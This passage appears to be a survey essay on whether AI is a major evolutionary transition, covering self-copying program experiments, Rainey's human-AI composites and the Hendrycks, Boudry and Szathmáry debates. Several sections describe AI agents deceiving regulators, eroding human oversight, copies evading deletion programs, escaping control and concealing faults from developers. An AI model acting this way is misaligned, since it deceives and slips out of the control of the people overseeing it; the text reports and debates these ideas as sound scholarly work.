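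Computers fit the definition well. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic. In a computer, a program controls the arithmetic, and with the programming language Fortran, a translator controls the writing of the program. In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin treats automation as the latest such transition in industry. Engines had replaced muscles, and computers were now taking over the control of engines.

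But a metasystem transition is a much broader concept than a major evolutionary transition. Turchin also counts the first spear with a stone point, because its maker combined two things into one. The Principia Cybernetica Web definition even includes changes in a single system that never reproduces, as long as a new level of control appears. AI could therefore easily qualify as a metasystem transition, but this would not show that it is comparable to the origin of the complex cell, since Fortran also qualifies.

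### Programs that began to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas also has experimental evidence. In *Computational Life* (2024), he, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most of the bytes did nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. The instructions can copy and change bytes in either half, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Programs received no rewards, and their number stayed the same.

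The mixture stayed close to random at first, but in 40 percent of the runs, self-copying programs took it over within 16,000 rounds. The experimenters detected these takeovers by compressing the contents of the memory, because near-identical copies compress much better than noise.

The programs that took over were rarely there at the start. Only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover within 128 rounds, whereas a single working self-copier planted in advance took over in 22 percent of runs in the same time. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, so mutation was not essential. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers came mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

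They also tested SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copier they managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, and a modified version allowed one of 25 bytes. Planted self-copiers spread quickly in both versions, but none arose by chance, even after billions of steps. Self-copiers seem likely to appear on their own only in languages that allow very short ones.

A lecture announcement, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), states that digital life like that in the successful runs evolves by symbiogenesis, in which small replicators merge into larger ones, rather than by the random mutation and selection that Darwinian theory usually presumes. It suggests that the same process may drive biological evolution. In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas finds all three features of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions in these mergers.

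*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, weakens this conclusion. It uses a new test that detects a single self-copier long before it takes over. The test places a program next to random bytes, lets it copy itself for several generations and checks whether the copies still work. When programs interacted, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were generated completely at random. But when the researchers drew half of the random bytes from the language's instructions, random generation took only 450,000 programs, about a tenth as many as interaction.

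Knierim and colleagues then restricted mergers, which they define as copying neighboring bytes that had never been copied together before. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they could no longer take over. The team still believes that recombination is powerful in biology, but no longer considers interaction between these programs an effective model of it.

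The experiments show that digital information can start to copy itself without anyone having designed it to, and can then spread through a whole population. But the programs were 64 bytes long, and any program could overwrite any other. The experiments don't show that AI and people are merging, or that mergers explain the major transitions.

### The features of 1995 applied to people and machines

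People have not lost the ability to reproduce independently, which is the first of the three features. Many people would die after the electromagnetic pulse because they need machines to stay alive, but the survivors could still have children without machines, as people did before electronics. A mitochondrion, by contrast, cannot reproduce outside its cell. Machines have not lost the ability to reproduce independently either, because they never had it.

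Division of labor between people and machines is easier to find. Machines calculate, store and search, while people still decide most of what the machines are used for. Gillings and colleagues point out that automated trading accounts for most stock market transactions and that AI runs electric grids. They think a fusion of people and machines could become a superorganism with little internal conflict, although they also consider it possible that the biological and digital codes will compete. But dividing labor is not enough to show a transition, since a farmer and a plow do that too. Specialization in an ant colony is evidence of a transition because the workers have given up their own reproduction for the colony's, which the engineers who run an electric grid have not done.

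The evidence is much better for the remaining change, a new way of storing and transmitting information. According to Gillings and colleagues, less than 1 percent of the information people stored with technology was digital in the mid-1980s, and more than 99 percent was by 2016. One could argue that only the medium changed, since a digital copy of a novel is still a novel that people have to read. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) take this view of writing in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, where they argue that it made language more durable and accurate but was not a new threshold.

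This argument works for novels but not for programs, which act without a reader. It works even less well for trained AI models. A child has to learn language from scratch, however well the parents speak it. An AI model's learned skills are stored in a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file gets a second model with the same skills. Neither genes nor language can pass on learned abilities completely and almost without error, so there is a good case that copying a model is a new kind of inheritance.

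Much digital information plays no part in this inheritance, though. A forgotten photograph on a server has no effect and leaves no copies. A lot of DNA also seems to do nothing, but organisms copy it when they reproduce, so its survival depends on their success. The photograph survives as long as somebody pays for the server. The case for a new kind of inheritance therefore rests on the small part of digital information that machines run, copy and build on, and the total number of bytes is a poor measure of that part.

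### What superintelligence would add

If digital inheritance is the transition, it began well before superintelligence. Even copying learned skills exactly does not depend on how skilled the model is, since a model that plays mediocre chess can be copied as exactly as one that does brilliant mathematics. On this point, Agüera y Arcas is right that no threshold of intelligence is needed.

A threshold could still matter. Turchin himself gives an example, which he calls the stairway effect. A small child at the foot of a giant staircase can't climb the first step. The child grows gradually and for years still can't climb it, but once it can climb one step, it can climb them all. Steady improvement in AI could have a similarly sudden effect if there is some step that AI systems can't yet take without people.

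Prokopenko and colleagues help to identify what that step might be. They consider the genetic code and language the two hardest steps on the way to a technological society, and they set three conditions for the kind of transition that produced them. There must be a symbolic code, something must interpret it, and the code must help to specify or maintain its own interpreter. DNA meets the third condition because it encodes the molecular machinery that reads it.

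Digital code clearly meets the first two conditions, since processors interpret programs. It meets the third only partly, because engineers use software to design processors and store the designs as files, but people still run the mines, factories and power stations needed to turn a design into a working machine. Prokopenko and colleagues do not apply their conditions to computers in this way. They are more concerned that AI could disrupt the language through which societies cooperate, and they consider it an open question what a new threshold at the level of society would be.

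A superintelligence that outperformed large organizations at virtually everything could in principle design its own processors and manage the industry that makes them. Digital information would then maintain the machines that read it, as DNA does, which would be a much larger change than better storage. But high intelligence would not be enough for this if people kept control of the factories, and it might not be necessary. The imaginary robots Marshall described in 1867 built others like themselves and needed only enough intelligence to find fuel.

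## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Copying a trained model may be a new kind of inheritance, but people and machines would become one evolutionary individual only if they came to reproduce as one. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, argues that this could happen soon. He thinks people are very unlikely ever to form anything like a beehive, but he considers a union of people and AI devices likely, even if nobody intends it. Such a union would be an egalitarian transition, because the partners are unrelated.

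### How the environment can supply inheritance

Rainey starts from the puzzle of how, in earlier transitions, groups of cells came to reproduce as bodies. Natural selection among groups cannot explain how this began, because it requires groups that already reproduce and resemble their parent groups. Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings impose variation, reproduction and heredity on groups that have none of their own.

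He illustrates it with a pond where microbes have used up most of the oxygen. Cells grow much better at the surface, but they need something to cling to, such as a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat that eventually collapses under its own weight. A cell from another mat then colonizes the empty reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, the empty reeds give them room to reproduce, and a new mat resembles its parent because a single cell founded it. Cells that use some of their energy to make glue grow more slowly, but their mats last longer and have more chances to found others. Selection therefore acts on mats, although the cells initially had no tendency to form groups.

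Rainey also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells, where an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had displaced the red one everywhere after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixtures survived because communities that turned green left no descendants, even though green cells still had an advantage inside each well.

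These communities relied on the experimenters to keep selecting them. Rainey expects that communities would evolve their own ways of keeping the balance, for instance a mutant red cell that interacts more with green ones. Communities whose offspring are reliably yellow would replace those whose offspring are yellow only by luck. In theoretical models, such interactions evolve, and offspring communities keep resembling their parents after the modelers remove the scaffold.

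The same recipe would work on groups of people only under a tyranny. Rainey imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group and forbids people to move between groups or have children with members of other groups. When a group reaches some target, the state splits it in two, and the halves replace groups that failed. Selection would then act on the groups, but only while the state enforced the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them.

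### Two generations of an imagined family

Pairing people with AI needs much less coercion, since people already reproduce and software is easy to copy. The only rule Rainey's proposal needs is that when a child receives an AI device, someone copies onto it what the parent's device has learned. Families already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions.

Imagine that the law requires this, and that the copies pass from mother to child. Anna's AI assistant has learned to look after her health and steer her towards reliable partners, and partly for that reason she has four children. Beth's has learned to keep her entertained at home, and she has two. Half of each woman's children are daughters. If the daughters have as many children as their mothers did, Anna's two daughters have eight between them and Beth's daughter has two. Anna's assistant and its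 copies make up half of the assistants in the first generation, two thirds in the second and four fifths in the third.

Lewontin's three conditions now hold for the pairs of person and assistant. The pairs differ, the differences affect how many children the person has, and each child's pair resembles the mother's. If every child instead got the same standard assistant from a shop, Anna would still have four children, but they would have no advantage over Beth's, because they would not inherit what her assistant had learned.

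The rule also ties the partners' interests together, since an assistant that harmed its user's family would leave fewer copies. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the devices too. For example, Anna's descendants might gradually lose abilities that their assistants always supply, because selection would no longer maintain those abilities. The law would then be unnecessary, because people would need their inherited assistants to thrive.

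It matters that the copies come from one parent, a lesson Rainey takes from mitochondria. If Anna's children also received their father's assistant, whichever assistant got people to use it more could spread even if its advice was worse.

One objection is that people have long made and handed down tools, and nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer are becoming one organism. Rainey grants that the two cases are strikingly similar and that a hammer can also affect its owner's survival. He replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas an AI device learns from a person and changes that person's behavior in real time, so the two can adapt to each other quickly. That is a good reason to expect dependence to develop faster. But the argument depends mostly on the copying rule, which could also apply to hammers if a law required parents to pass them on.

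### People in the place of mitochondria

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, later widened the question from personal devices to AI in general. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that people and AI could come to function as one individual on which selection acts as a whole. They consider a global AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Competition and economic pressure could embed it in society without anyone planning it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarizes the possible result as people becoming "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

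Rainey and Hochberg compare the possible merger of humans and AI to the origin of the complex cell. The archaeon and the bacterium probably began with a loose, possibly hostile relationship and only later became parts of one cell. They suggest that AI would be the informational center that coordinates behavior, memory and decisions, while people would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because the cell came from two lineages that each reproduced independently, whereas people made AI. In that respect, AI is more like farming or language, which also changed human evolution.

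The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists current early signs that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. AI systems influence whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they can reach. People also train the systems that then shape their behavior, and are finding it harder to manage without them. These are signs of influence and dependence, not evidence that people and AI have begun to reproduce together.

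Hochberg says in the same release that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms, but this offers little reassurance to those who would lose their autonomy. Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. People could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having invented AI would not protect them.

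### Three routes to a composite individual

Rainey's 2026 paper discusses how AI differs from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. He calls a transition autogenic if a lineage itself produces a new component that parents then pass to their offspring. Most novelties that arise within a lineage do not lead to a transition. A duplicated gene changes how a cell works but remains part of the same cell, and tools and language change human lives without joining people into new individuals. He distinguishes three ways AI might go further than tools and language.

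On the first route, AI persists without reproducing. Developers retrain and update a system, it retains the improvements, and it continues to shape how people live. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description. Such a system can change human evolution. If everyone found partners through the same AI, and people who got on well with it had more children, their heritable traits would become more common. But only the people reproduce. Everyone is paired with the same AI, so the pairs differ only in their human half, and no pair reproduces as a unit. Rainey also considers a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems, but he still places such systems largely outside full individuality as long as the combination itself doesn't reproduce.

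AI systems might instead reproduce, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, and then enter partnerships with people. This possibility is the closest to the origin of the complex cell, and it has the same difficulty that the partners' interests can diverge. Something would have to keep those interests aligned, such as penalties for cheating or the freedom to choose another partner. *Cognition spaces* (2026) sets similar conditions for the integration of AI with people to become a major transition. AI would have to gain real agency and evolve autonomously, and there would have to be ways to suppress conflict and to inherit traits collectively.

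In the remaining case, AI becomes part of human development, as in the imagined family. The AI need not be encoded in human DNA, because a reliable rule of transmission is enough. Rainey compares this with dams and tools. A beaver's dam, for example, may outlast its builder and help later generations, but it is normally part of their surroundings. An assistant that every child receives from a parent would be part of the child's inheritance, so the person and the assistant could have a line of descent as a pair. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The result could be much the same as in a partnership with independent AI lineages, since in both cases the pair would vary, reproduce and pass on its traits.

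Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce a new evolving population from within. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish such as clams spread from one animal to another. They began as ordinary body cells that escaped the body's controls, and they have kept mutating and evolving by natural selection long after the animals they came from died. So being made by people does not prevent AI from becoming an evolutionary lineage. But the cancers also show that a new lineage can form without joining a larger individual, since the tumors still harm their hosts.

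Rainey thinks the outcome can be different. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group sometimes came to spread the group, rather like an animal's egg and sperm cells. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a cancer cell inherits from normal cells everything it needs to divide, whereas an AI model needs computers and somebody or something to copy it.

Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) is more cautious than the 2023 paper. It "does not predict that this will happen" and only sets out how biologists could recognize such a transition.

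### What a single superintelligence would lack

On this test, which an ordinary bacterium passes, a superintelligence that persisted without offspring would not be an evolutionary individual, however capable it was. The people who depended on it would not become parts of one either. Even if it ran the economy, improved itself for centuries and decided who had children, there would be no population of human–AI composites with parents and descendants.

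*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) discusses the distinction between selection for surviving longer, for growing faster, and for leaving more offspring. A microbe that lies dormant through hard times succeeds by surviving, and an aspen that spreads across a hillside as one clone succeeds by growing. A single superintelligence could succeed in both ways. But the biologist Daniel McShea argues that only reproduction lets selection build the complex adaptations of a highly integrated individual.

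That limit matters less for a machine, because engineers, or the machine itself, could design complex improvements. A superintelligence's lack of offspring is therefore weak evidence about how powerful it could become. Millions of copies that all received the same updates would not count as offspring, because they would be more like the stems of the aspen than like separate trees. Copies might count if they diverged and passed on their differences.

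### Updates, fashions and human generations

Composites of people and inherited AI are the better candidates, but they face two practical problems. AI spreads between unrelated people, and it changes much faster than human generations turn over.

Rainey's discussion of the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the human body, shows how strict the first requirement is. He says a person and their microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and no others arrived afterwards. An AI assistant that receives updates from a company is more like a microbiome that gains new microbes every day. If Anna's assistant gives unusually good advice, the company can copy the improvement to Beth's overnight. The advice would become more common, but it would no longer help Anna have more grandchildren than Beth.

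The difference in speed makes this worse. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare genetic and cultural change with a formula that breeders use:

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* ÷ *G*

Here Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per unit of time, *h*² is the share of the variation that is inherited, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the generation time. For genes, *G* is the time between the births of parents and their children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If friends pass on a useful AI habit after a month and a family passes one on after 25 years, the habit that spreads among friends evolves 300 times as fast, everything else being equal.

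AI companies also replace their models within months. With a new model every six months, Anna's assistant would be replaced 50 times in a 25-year generation. If each replacement kept 90 percent of what made the assistant distinctive, only about half a percent would be left to inherit at the end of that generation. If each kept 99 percent, about 60 percent would be left. Inheritance is therefore possible only if the personal part of an assistant, such as its memory of the family and its settings, moves almost intact from one model to the next. This is plausible, since people already move their data from old phones to new ones.

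Rainey's main answer to sideways spread is that the scaffold, a law making parents pass on their AI assistants, would create the line of descent that AI lacks. Inheritance would not need to be perfect at first. In the experiment with red and green bacteria, offspring communities resembled their parents only loosely, yet selection maintained the mixtures. But those bacteria could not move between wells. To isolate AI in the same way, the law would also have to keep out most of what companies, governments and other users wanted to add to the assistants.

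Rainey doubts that the information could ever be free of outside influence, and he worries that a state or religious group could use it to bias people's behavior towards its own goals. He treats this as a political danger, but it is also a problem for his argument, because the same influence on every family's assistant would make children's assistants resemble one another instead of their parents'.

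The 2026 paper has a better answer to the problem of speed, which is that the composite could be a business. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests this could change once an AI system holds a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Its owners could copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new staff and create a firm much like the first. A generation might then last a year or two, and competition would favor the firms that copied themselves most reliably. People would keep their jobs insofar as they followed the system's routines.

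Such firms could plausibly form a Darwinian population. But they would fail West and colleagues' stricter condition for a transition in individuality, because employees can resign and can have children whether or not the firm has descendants. The firm would select its workers but not control their reproduction, so it would have much less control over them than a cell has over its mitochondria.

### Human society as an earlier candidate

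Some researchers think that people were becoming parts of a larger individual long before AI. Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century, and the idea later fell into disrepute. According to Carmel and colleagues, it has returned over the past two decades. In their 2023 collection, Yohay Carmel looks for three signs of a transition: larger groups, more specialization and members who can no longer live apart from the whole. He finds six steps, from the first farming settlements through cities, states and empires to today's global network.

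Dinah Davison and Richard Michod, in the same collection, propose that the new individuals are groups of traditions. Hunting large animals, for example, requires traditions for making tools, killing the animal and processing the meat, and each is of little use without the others. Nejad Kourki replies that a tradition is more like a trait, such as a bird's song, than like the bird. Nejad Kourki also responds to Carmel's evidence, accepting that people have become more dependent on one another but denying that this makes societies reproduce.

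McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, adds that parts usually become simpler as a larger individual forms, and that there is little evidence of this in humans. He also notes that people's specialization is mostly behavioral and mostly reversible. A baker can become a nurse, whereas a skin cell normally remains a skin cell. People's reliance on AI today is similarly reversible, since they can change assistants or learn to do a task themselves.

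Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, take a different approach in a 2025 *BioScience* paper. They argue that human inheritance is shifting from genes to culture, and that this is shifting individuality from persons to groups, because culture tends to solve problems for groups. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives eyeglasses and cesarean sections as examples. Both solve problems that natural selection once acted on, and both depend on institutions that no individual could maintain alone. Waring and Wood think that if the transition were ever completed, people's descendants might be societal "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through culture.

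To make this testable, Waring and Wood define two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of people's traits that culture explains, out of what culture and genes explain together. The other is the share of the variation in fitness (roughly, in how many surviving children people have) that is due to their group:

*T*<sub>ω</sub> = variance between groups ÷ total variance

If differences between countries accounted for 30 percent of the variation in fitness, *T*<sub>ω</sub> would be 0.3. A completed transition would bring both numbers close to 1. These measures improve on loose comparisons between societies and organisms, but a high value would show only that a person's fitness depends heavily on their group, not that groups have offspring. Nejad Kourki objects that societies mostly grow and spread without producing daughter societies. If Waring and Wood are nonetheless right, AI looks more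 like another part of the culture that is absorbing individual people than a new partner for them.

### Evolutionary individuals and cognitive individuals

Even a successful merger in Rainey's sense might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one, or vice versa. Anna and her inherited assistant could start a line of human-AI pairs that reproduces for a thousand years, with each pair still a person and an adviser. A childless scientist and an AI system could come to think as a single mind without leaving any descendants.

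For Shi, a cognitive individual needs a common store of meaningful content that both partners maintain and revise over time. He distinguishes five levels of integration:

1. A person uses AI as a tool and could stop without changing how they think.
2. AI helps a person to organize or retrieve information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results.
3. Person and AI develop stable routines in which each regularly responds to the other.
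4. They share records, so that what they do next depends on their joint history.
5. They jointly maintain memories of events that both can use for many purposes and correct in light of the person's goals.

Shi considers the second level common today, the third emerging, the fourth possible with current AI agents, and the fifth "not established". Reaching the fifth level takes more than an indispensable AI. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside aid. Better evidence would be that a person's recollections changed the AI's record, that the AI's reminders measurably changed what the person later remembered, and that both could use the result in other tasks.

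In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) use another criterion, based on information theory. They model a person, a generative AI system and the person's wider environment as three players in a game, and measure how much information passes between them. By this measure, the simulated person and AI can form a single individual. The model can also be used to examine whether a chatbot is a parasite that feeds on the information people give it. Because the measure is based on information exchanged during an interaction, a pair can count as one individual without having offspring.

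## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

AI could pass the selection test without merging with people, as long as a population of AI systems meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will create such a population. He expects selection to favor selfish AI, which pursues its own interests with little regard for people.

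### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks expects companies and governments to use many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and to give them different goals and restrictions, which supplies variation. He expects developers to copy the designs that do well, which supplies heredity, and the other designs to disappear.

Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has every option the first one has, plus some profitable illegal ones. If it judges the risk well, it earns more, and other companies copy it, even if none of them wants a dishonest agent.

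Hendrycks thinks human oversight will weaken for a similar reason. Once an agent has worked for months or years without needing correction, its owners stop checking its work, because checking costs money. They give it vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to competitors that do. A careful developer can't solve the problem by building a considerate AI, because less considerate ones will outcompete it. He also expects this to happen quickly, since selection depends on the number of generations, and several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

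Evolution has produced cooperation too, mainly among relatives and among animals that can return favors. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from an AI that was better than them at everything, because it would not be related to them and would have little use for their favors.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute because Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet. The second half is less certain, because selection favors whatever leaves more copies, and which AI systems get copied depends on who does the copying and what they want.

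### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is unlikely to leave offspring. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

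Under one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI chose to develop it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Developers will probably also weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

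Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, however. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

They also use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI developers borrow ideas from rival products, so lines of descent mix. They sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas a typical mutation is small. Most importantly, they can foresee some of the effects of their choices. Each of these differences makes AI development less like the evolution of finches, though Lewontin's conditions still hold.

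Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became much safer despite commercial competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is a harder case. Inspectors can check a reactor for known dangers such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways to list, and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

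The aviation example is also less reassuring than it looks, because airline passengers care about safety for their own sake. A company whose AI agent deceives regulators or rivals may profit while others bear the harm, so its customers have no particular reason to leave. Liability laws could change that, and Boudry and Friederich's optimism depends partly on such laws. But then domestication is not enough by itself, because the protection comes from the law.

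### The case for evolvable AI

In April 2026 Szathmáry took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, written with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn of AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish a breeder setting, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

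They worry more about the ecosystem setting. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, for example, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

Müller and his co-authors are not much reassured by breeding either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect the farmers' control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a system that is better at planning and at understanding people may also be better at deceiving them and escaping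 their control. People can control cattle largely because they are cleverer than cattle, and breeding AI systems for cognitive ability would remove that advantage.

Imperfect control could make matters worse by selecting for AI systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose people use a program to delete 1,000 unauthorized copies of an AI system, and one copy can evade it. If the program deletes 99 percent of the others, about ten ordinary copies survive along with the evader, and evaders rise from 0.1 percent of the population to about 9 percent. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and people run the program again, evaders will be about 91 percent. Only a program that deleted every copy would avoid this, which is why the institute's statement calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

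None of this requires superintelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence at all, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that robots as intelligent as animals could do serious harm, particularly if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. AI systems and people also use some of the same resources, so AI systems that replicated efficiently would eventually take some that people need. They could also evolve faster than organisms, because they could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design rather than relying on chance mutations.

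Szathmáry and his co-authors suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition because it would change both what evolves and what it is made of. They call the possible result "Life 2.0". They think the important threshold is the level of complexity at which AI can evolve to become still more complex, and they consider AGI arbitrary by comparison.

The claim that AI is a major transition is stronger than the claim that it meets Lewontin's conditions, and present evidence does not establish it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, notes that the trends the paper describes, such as growing complexity and AI agents working in teams, resemble what happens in major transitions. But similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The commentary would count an entirely new realm of intelligent life as a major transition, and also a human–machine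 symbiosis that produced a new kind of individual. Szathmáry himself thinks nobody can predict which transitions will be major, so he can claim only that AI is a possible one.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry replied with a short commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the April paper. He also wrote a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, named after the enchanted brooms in Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice. The three researchers answered him in the *Proceedings* on July 2.

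One disagreement is about who does the selecting. The April paper had argued that domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, social media platforms might then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to get past security filters. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Medieval farmers shaped their crops without any central plan, he argues, and breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type. If a platform breeds AI to be addictive, he blames the platform, as one would blame a tobacco company for cigarettes. He is right that this is not blind selection, but such an AI would still harm people, and Boudry and Friederich had already granted that domesticated AI can be dangerous.

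Boudry also denies that selecting for intelligence selects for a will to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay every grandmaster, yet they are as easy to control as ever. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that people will have to judge complex AI by its behavior, as breeders judge animals, and that tests of behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, but a system used a hundred million times a day will fail about a hundred times daily.

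In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, Boudry agrees that such testing is risky but points out that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is limited because a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy. Chess skill is also unusually safe to select for, because a program can't win a game by deceiving its owners, but an agent that runs a business might well profit from deceiving them.

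Boudry argues that current language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where it fits the story, just as they profess undying love in a romance. When developers notice such behavior, they retrain the model, which is selection against deceit. Müller and colleagues reply that it matters little whether deception comes from evolution or training, because either way it gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

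Boudry's rejoinder seems too strong in saying that a model has nothing at stake because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Developers release models that pass their tests and build new ones from them, so a model that concealed a fault would be more likely to have successors. Still, Boudry and Friederich had good reason to doubt that this would amount to Darwinian evolution. Selfishness would have to build up over many generations of models without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it, and neither Boudry nor Friederich had seen a convincing reason to expect that.

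The main dispute is over how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes by breaking into other computers. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it could lead to an ecosystem setting. Their April paper had also described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. This system keeps an archive of AI agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests whether the new versions program better. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests, which largely determine which agents have offspring. The process is an advanced form of breeding, and none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

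The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry thinks the comparison undermines the paper's argument, because the virus's lineage evolved in wild animals over an immense period, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues say they meant instead that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known beforehand and that stricter rules could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, or that regulation could have done more than lower the risk.

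They also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and want policy to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, including the collapse of society. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from the pollution of fossil fuels burned in its place. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

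The two sides still agree that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, that governments should ban the release of self-replicating AI, and that such systems would be very hard to eradicate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, adds that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Boudry even thinks a release is likely eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites in nature rarely wipe out their hosts. But feral AI might not need people as a parasite needs its host. It might instead compete with them for electricity and computers, and Boudry himself mentions that humans drove several large animals to extinction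 in such a competition. He answers that people, unlike those animals, would have clever allies in domesticated AI, though much would then depend on that AI staying domesticated.

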